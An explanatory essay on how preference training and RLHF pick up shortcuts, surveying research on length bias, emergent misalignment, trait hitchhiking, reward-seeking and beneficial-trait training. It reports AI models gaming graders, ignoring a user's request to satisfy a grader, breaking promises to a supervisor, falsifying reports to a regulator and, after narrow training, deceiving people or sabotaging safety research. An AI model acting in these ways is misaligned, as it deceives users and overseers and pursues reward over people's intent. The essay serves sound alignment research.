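The usual measurements can't distinguish these models. A developer who suspects that a model relies on length can check the held-out pairs in which the shorter answer was labeled better. The first model gets all of them wrong, while the second gets half of them right, because in its data the shorter answer really is better in half of those pairs and the other half are mislabeled. This check works only for a shortcut that somebody has thought of.

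Singhal and colleagues measured how much of RLHF's improvement came from length. They grouped responses from before and after reinforcement learning by length and calculated how much the reward rose within each group. They also replaced the learned reward model with a formula based only on how close a response came to a target length.

| Dataset | Reward gain not explained by length | Win rate over SFT, learned reward | Win rate over SFT, length-only reward |
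|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, average response length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, and nearly all of the gain in reward came from that increase. The learned reward models did not beat the length formula by more than two points on any of the three datasets.

The language models used as judges may have favored long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the model trained on the length formula wrote 118 tokens on average and beat the SFT model 56% of the time. Picking the longest of eight SFT responses gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to be more descriptive to write longer responses. Without the penalty, the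 win rate was 53%. Pursuing a shortcut can therefore improve responses for a while, which makes the shortcut harder to notice.

Another approach was to balance the training data so that longer answers had no advantage. On WebGPT, this lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from having fewer comparisons, but the drop still suggests that the original model had learned little apart from length. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation (0.67 to 0.62). A data augmentation method worked better, lowering the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy on any of the three datasets.

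### A cue that took a hundred steps to learn

Cheng and colleagues' DPO run shows how quickly a model can learn a cue in the comparisons it trains on. Their 8-billion-parameter model was supposed to work through each problem in a reasoning block before answering, but supervised fine-tuning had damaged it, and it left the block empty in 64.5% of responses. The main purpose of the DPO stage was to restore this reasoning.

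The dataset contained 12,204 comparisons built from the model's own responses. In 88.1% of them, only one response had a reasoning block. If that response was always the chosen one, a rule that picked it and guessed on the remaining pairs would be right 94% of the time. Held-out accuracy reached 98.5% after 100 steps, or 14% of one epoch, and rose only 0.7 points over the rest of the epoch. A larger model had a harder task, since only 1.3% of its pairs had a block in just one response, and its accuracy leveled off at 92.6%.

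Cheng and colleagues wanted the model to learn the block as a cue, and it did. After DPO, the smaller model reasoned on all eight of their test prompts, and its average benchmark score rose from 49.0 to 59.2, recovering half of what it had lost in SFT.

The comparisons also contained a cue that Cheng and colleagues hadn't meant to teach, because their selection procedure required the chosen response to have a longer final answer than the rejected one. But the benchmark's instructions were to reply with only the letter of the correct option. The share of replies that did so fell from 99% before SFT to 70% after it and 10% after DPO. They blame the selection procedure, which favored length and didn't reward following instructions. Held-out accuracy couldn't reveal the problem, because they had selected the held-out pairs the same way. They note that both runs would have looked successful from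 the training curves alone.

### Several rules that fit the same data

In each of these cases, more than one rule fits the comparisons, which researchers call underspecification. The training data doesn't determine what the model will do when the rules give different results.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known examples. An agent in a video game received a reward for collecting a coin, but learned to run to the right, which had always led to the coin. A program for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays learned to recognize which hospital had taken the picture. The game agent is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The agent could still run and jump through an unfamiliar level, but it didn't go for the coin.

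This differs from overfitting because the agent would do well on new levels with the coin in the usual place. Adding more of those levels wouldn't help. Training has to include situations where the two rules lead to different behavior, and these may be rare. If one comparison in 10,000 distinguishes an intended rule from a shortcut, a random dataset of 10,000 comparisons has a 37% chance of containing none that do.

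Interpolation could make this problem worse. A large model that has learned "longer is better" can memorize the exceptions and keep the shortcut, while a small model can't memorize them and has to find a better rule to lower its loss further. But a large model might also find the better rule sooner because it starts with richer features. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how easy each rule is to learn.

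Training history also affects how a model generalizes. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used over 100 training pipelines to train agents on one or more tasks in sequence, then observed them in more than 250 new environments. They identify salient features as one influence on how the agents generalized. In preference data, length and format are salient in this sense, while factual accuracy is often hard to see.

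### Narrow training that changes behavior broadly

Sometimes a model learns a rule much broader than its training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues described one such case, emergent misalignment. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this and later work as showing that models that learn a narrow kind of misbehavior, such as writing insecure code, can begin to give harmful advice, deceive people or sabotage safety research, though none of this was in their training data.

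Underspecification may explain this. The examples fit both the rule "write insecure code when someone asks for this sort of program" and the rule "behave maliciously". A model trained on a lot of text about malicious people may easily adopt the second rule. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe a similar hypothesis, that narrow training selects a harmful persona, which then determines behavior in many other areas.

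Teaching a model to cheat on its training tasks can have a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which such training increased misaligned behavior on unrelated prompts. Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy. Developers tell the model during training that the cheating is acceptable, so the examples no longer suggest a model that defies its instructions.

This is another reason to consider what the wrong labels in preference training have in common. Random mistakes don't suggest any particular character, so even a model that memorizes them is unlikely to generalize from them. But a few hundred labels that all favor a confident falsehood could teach a model that deception is acceptable. This is an inference from other kinds of training, and testing it directly on DPO would be useful.

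### How reinforcement learning spreads traits nobody rewarded

In reinforcement learning, unlike in DPO, the language model isn't trained directly on the preference labels, so it can't memorize a wrong one. But when training makes the model's high-scoring responses more likely, it also makes any other traits they share more likely.

Suppose half of a model's responses are good and half are poor. Flattery appears in 40% of the good responses and 20% of the poor ones, so 30% of all responses flatter the user. If training with a grader that scores only quality raises the share of good responses to 75%, and the rate of flattery within each group stays the same, the overall share of flattering responses rises to 35%.

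The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes this effect. For a fixed set of possible responses, it reduces to

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a response that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in the trait's frequency, and training multiplies a response's probability by $w$. In the example, $w$ is 1.5 for good responses and 0.5 for poor ones, and the covariance is 0.05, which matches the rise from 30% to 35%.

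*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a simple policy that stores a separate probability for every response. The reward depended on a hidden measure of quality, and the trait was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation closely matched the change. A trait that none of the responses displayed could not spread. A model's tendencies before training therefore limit which unintended traits reinforcement learning can amplify.

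Reward-seeking may correlate with reward almost everywhere. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader will reward and does that, whether or not its developers or users would approve. Højmark and colleagues give an example from an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 model. The user asked for an odd number, but other text in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model ignored the user's request. They picked this transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common the behavior is.

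Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model.

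A simplified calculation shows why variety could matter. Suppose a model uses a task-specific habit 100 times as often as it reasons about its grader, both earn full reward, and each update makes a rewarded strategy 5% more common relative to the rest. After 100 updates on one task, the habit is still 100 times as common. If the updates instead cover 100 different tasks, each habit is reinforced once, while reasoning about the grader is reinforced 100 times and grows by a factor of about 130. It is then more common than any single habit. In the toy model, too, a rarer starting tendency to seek reward can dominate if the training is varied enough.

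Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the same point about widely applicable patterns and extends it to scheming, in which a model behaves well only to protect a hidden long-term goal. A schemer has to do some extra reasoning to connect good behavior to its goal. If training never uses that reasoning, the reasoning may fade and leave a model that only seeks reward. The argument is theoretical and could fail if the extra reasoning takes very little computation.

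### Testing whether a model follows its grader

If a grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, a reward-seeker and a well-aligned model behave identically. Developers usually fix a shortcut by adding training situations in which it fails, but a reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly will get the maximum reward in those too. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models had learned about their grader and tested whether the models' behavior also changed.

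Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two styles. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader rather than the users. The researchers used documents instead of a prompt, which would have been simpler, because models sometimes recognize such a prompt as a test and choose the answer they think will look good.

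Describing one party's preference at a time didn't show whose preferences a model had learned to follow. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents about a fictional EU law on coding style and adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership would support the law. Describing two parties with conflicting preferences removes this ambiguity.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one each to please the grader, users and the leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, but the user-pleasing version leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four coding tests. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the original model's existing lean toward the grader and to weak training of that version. A small lean toward the grader is therefore not strong evidence of reward-seeking.

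They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and EU law. The gaps between pairs of parties that didn't include the grader changed much less, so later checkpoints probably weren't just better at remembering the documents. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

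Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Ratio of the odds |
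|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at about the higher rate before it trained on any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped it from breaking the promise. Its honesty depended much more than the early checkpoint's on what it had learned about the grader. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. The documents described situations much like the promise test, which probably made the effect easier to produce in that test than it would be elsewhere.

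Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests also followed the grader more. For one coding style, the average shift toward the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

Reward-seeking may also be absent in some models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may differ from o3's in ways that matter. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

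All of this concerns reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks such as coding. It is more relevant to RLHF than to DPO, because DPO does not reward a model for discovering new ways to please a grader.

### Whether comparisons select values the model already has

On a more hopeful view, a pretrained model may already represent the values its developers intend, because its training text describes many honest, careless and flattering people. Preference training would then only have to select those values, not teach them from scratch. A modest number of comparisons might be enough, and memorizing some wrong labels afterward would do little harm.

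Suppose a model already has two tendencies it could adopt, preferring accurate answers or preferring agreeable ones, and both are equally plausible at first. The judges value accuracy, but 20% of their labels are wrong at random. When the tendencies favor different answers, a label for the accurate answer is four times as likely from judges who value accuracy as from equally error-prone judges who value agreeableness. After ten such pairs, eight of them labeled in favor of accuracy, the odds are $4^{8-2}$, or 4,096 to 1, that accuracy is the judges' standard. Training a network isn't the same as updating probabilities, but the calculation shows how a few comparisons could determine which tendency the model learns, despite the noise.

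This example also shows two ways the hopeful view can fail. Even a million pairs leave the odds at 1 to 1 if both tendencies favor the same answer on every pair. If the judges' shared taste for agreement had led them to choose the agreeable answer eight times out of ten, the model would have learned the wrong tendency just as quickly.

Im and Li's finding that good representations help models tolerate reversed labels fits the hopeful view. So does the success of InstructGPT's reward models with unfamiliar labelers, although those labelers could have made the same errors as the familiar ones.

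Jagadeesh and colleagues tested the idea more directly, using reinforcement learning. They described 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations that test these traits in 12 domains. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. They trained one model on a mix of 5% this data and 95% ordinary reinforcement learning data, and a baseline on ordinary data alone, using the same amount of computation.

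The model trained with the added data did better on 44 of 53 separately built evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 of them, and the model was significantly worse on three. The tests covered deception, cheating on code, safety and health, and many used formats unlike the training conversations. For example, the model was less deceptive when using tools, though the added data had not trained good behavior with tools.

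A stricter version of the experiment limited the added data to health. The model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of cheating on code and of deception in a model's written reasoning. When Jagadeesh and colleagues instead removed all health and science conversations from the added data, the model still improved on health evaluations. A tendency that the model applies across subjects, rather than overlapping subject matter, can therefore explain the gains. This broad improvement is the reverse of emergent misalignment.

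They also looked for such general tendencies by comparing the scores of many OpenAI models on different alignment evaluations. The scores were only weakly correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.107. A single underlying factor explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with the 15.3% to 20.8% typically expected by chance. Different kinds of good behavior therefore seem to have something in common, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained, so a model could be unusually truthful and still resist correction.

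Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models and their own training data. They reproduced the core results on GPT-OSS-20B, including better scores in domains left out of training and more resistance to prompts to play a harmful character. The results were much weaker on the other models they tried. They suspect their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. Either way, a small amount of training may not be enough to make a model behave well, even if it already has knowledge of good behavior.

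These experiments support only part of the hopeful view. The added conversations deliberately involved conflicting values, pressure or uncertain facts, where an intended rule and a shortcut can favor different responses. Ordinary preference datasets contain many easy pairs where both favor the same response. The experiments also used explicit criteria instead of noisy comparisons, and didn't test whether a model that has memorized wrong labels keeps its good tendencies.

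Højmark and colleagues' work implies that a model could have improved on dozens of alignment tests merely by getting better at working out what graders want. Jagadeesh and colleagues have some evidence that this is not what happened. They trained both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, and the one with beneficial-trait training kept better alignment scores afterward. It also resisted harmful prompts better, while developers could still steer it toward beneficial behavior. They say that the cause of this resistance needs further study.

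A stronger test would combine the two methods. Researchers could take a model with beneficial-trait training and train one copy on documents in which graders reward deception and another on documents in which graders reward honesty. They could then compare how often each copy deceives people. If both stayed honest, that would be much better evidence that the model had learned the intended values than another high score on a test whose grader rewards honesty.
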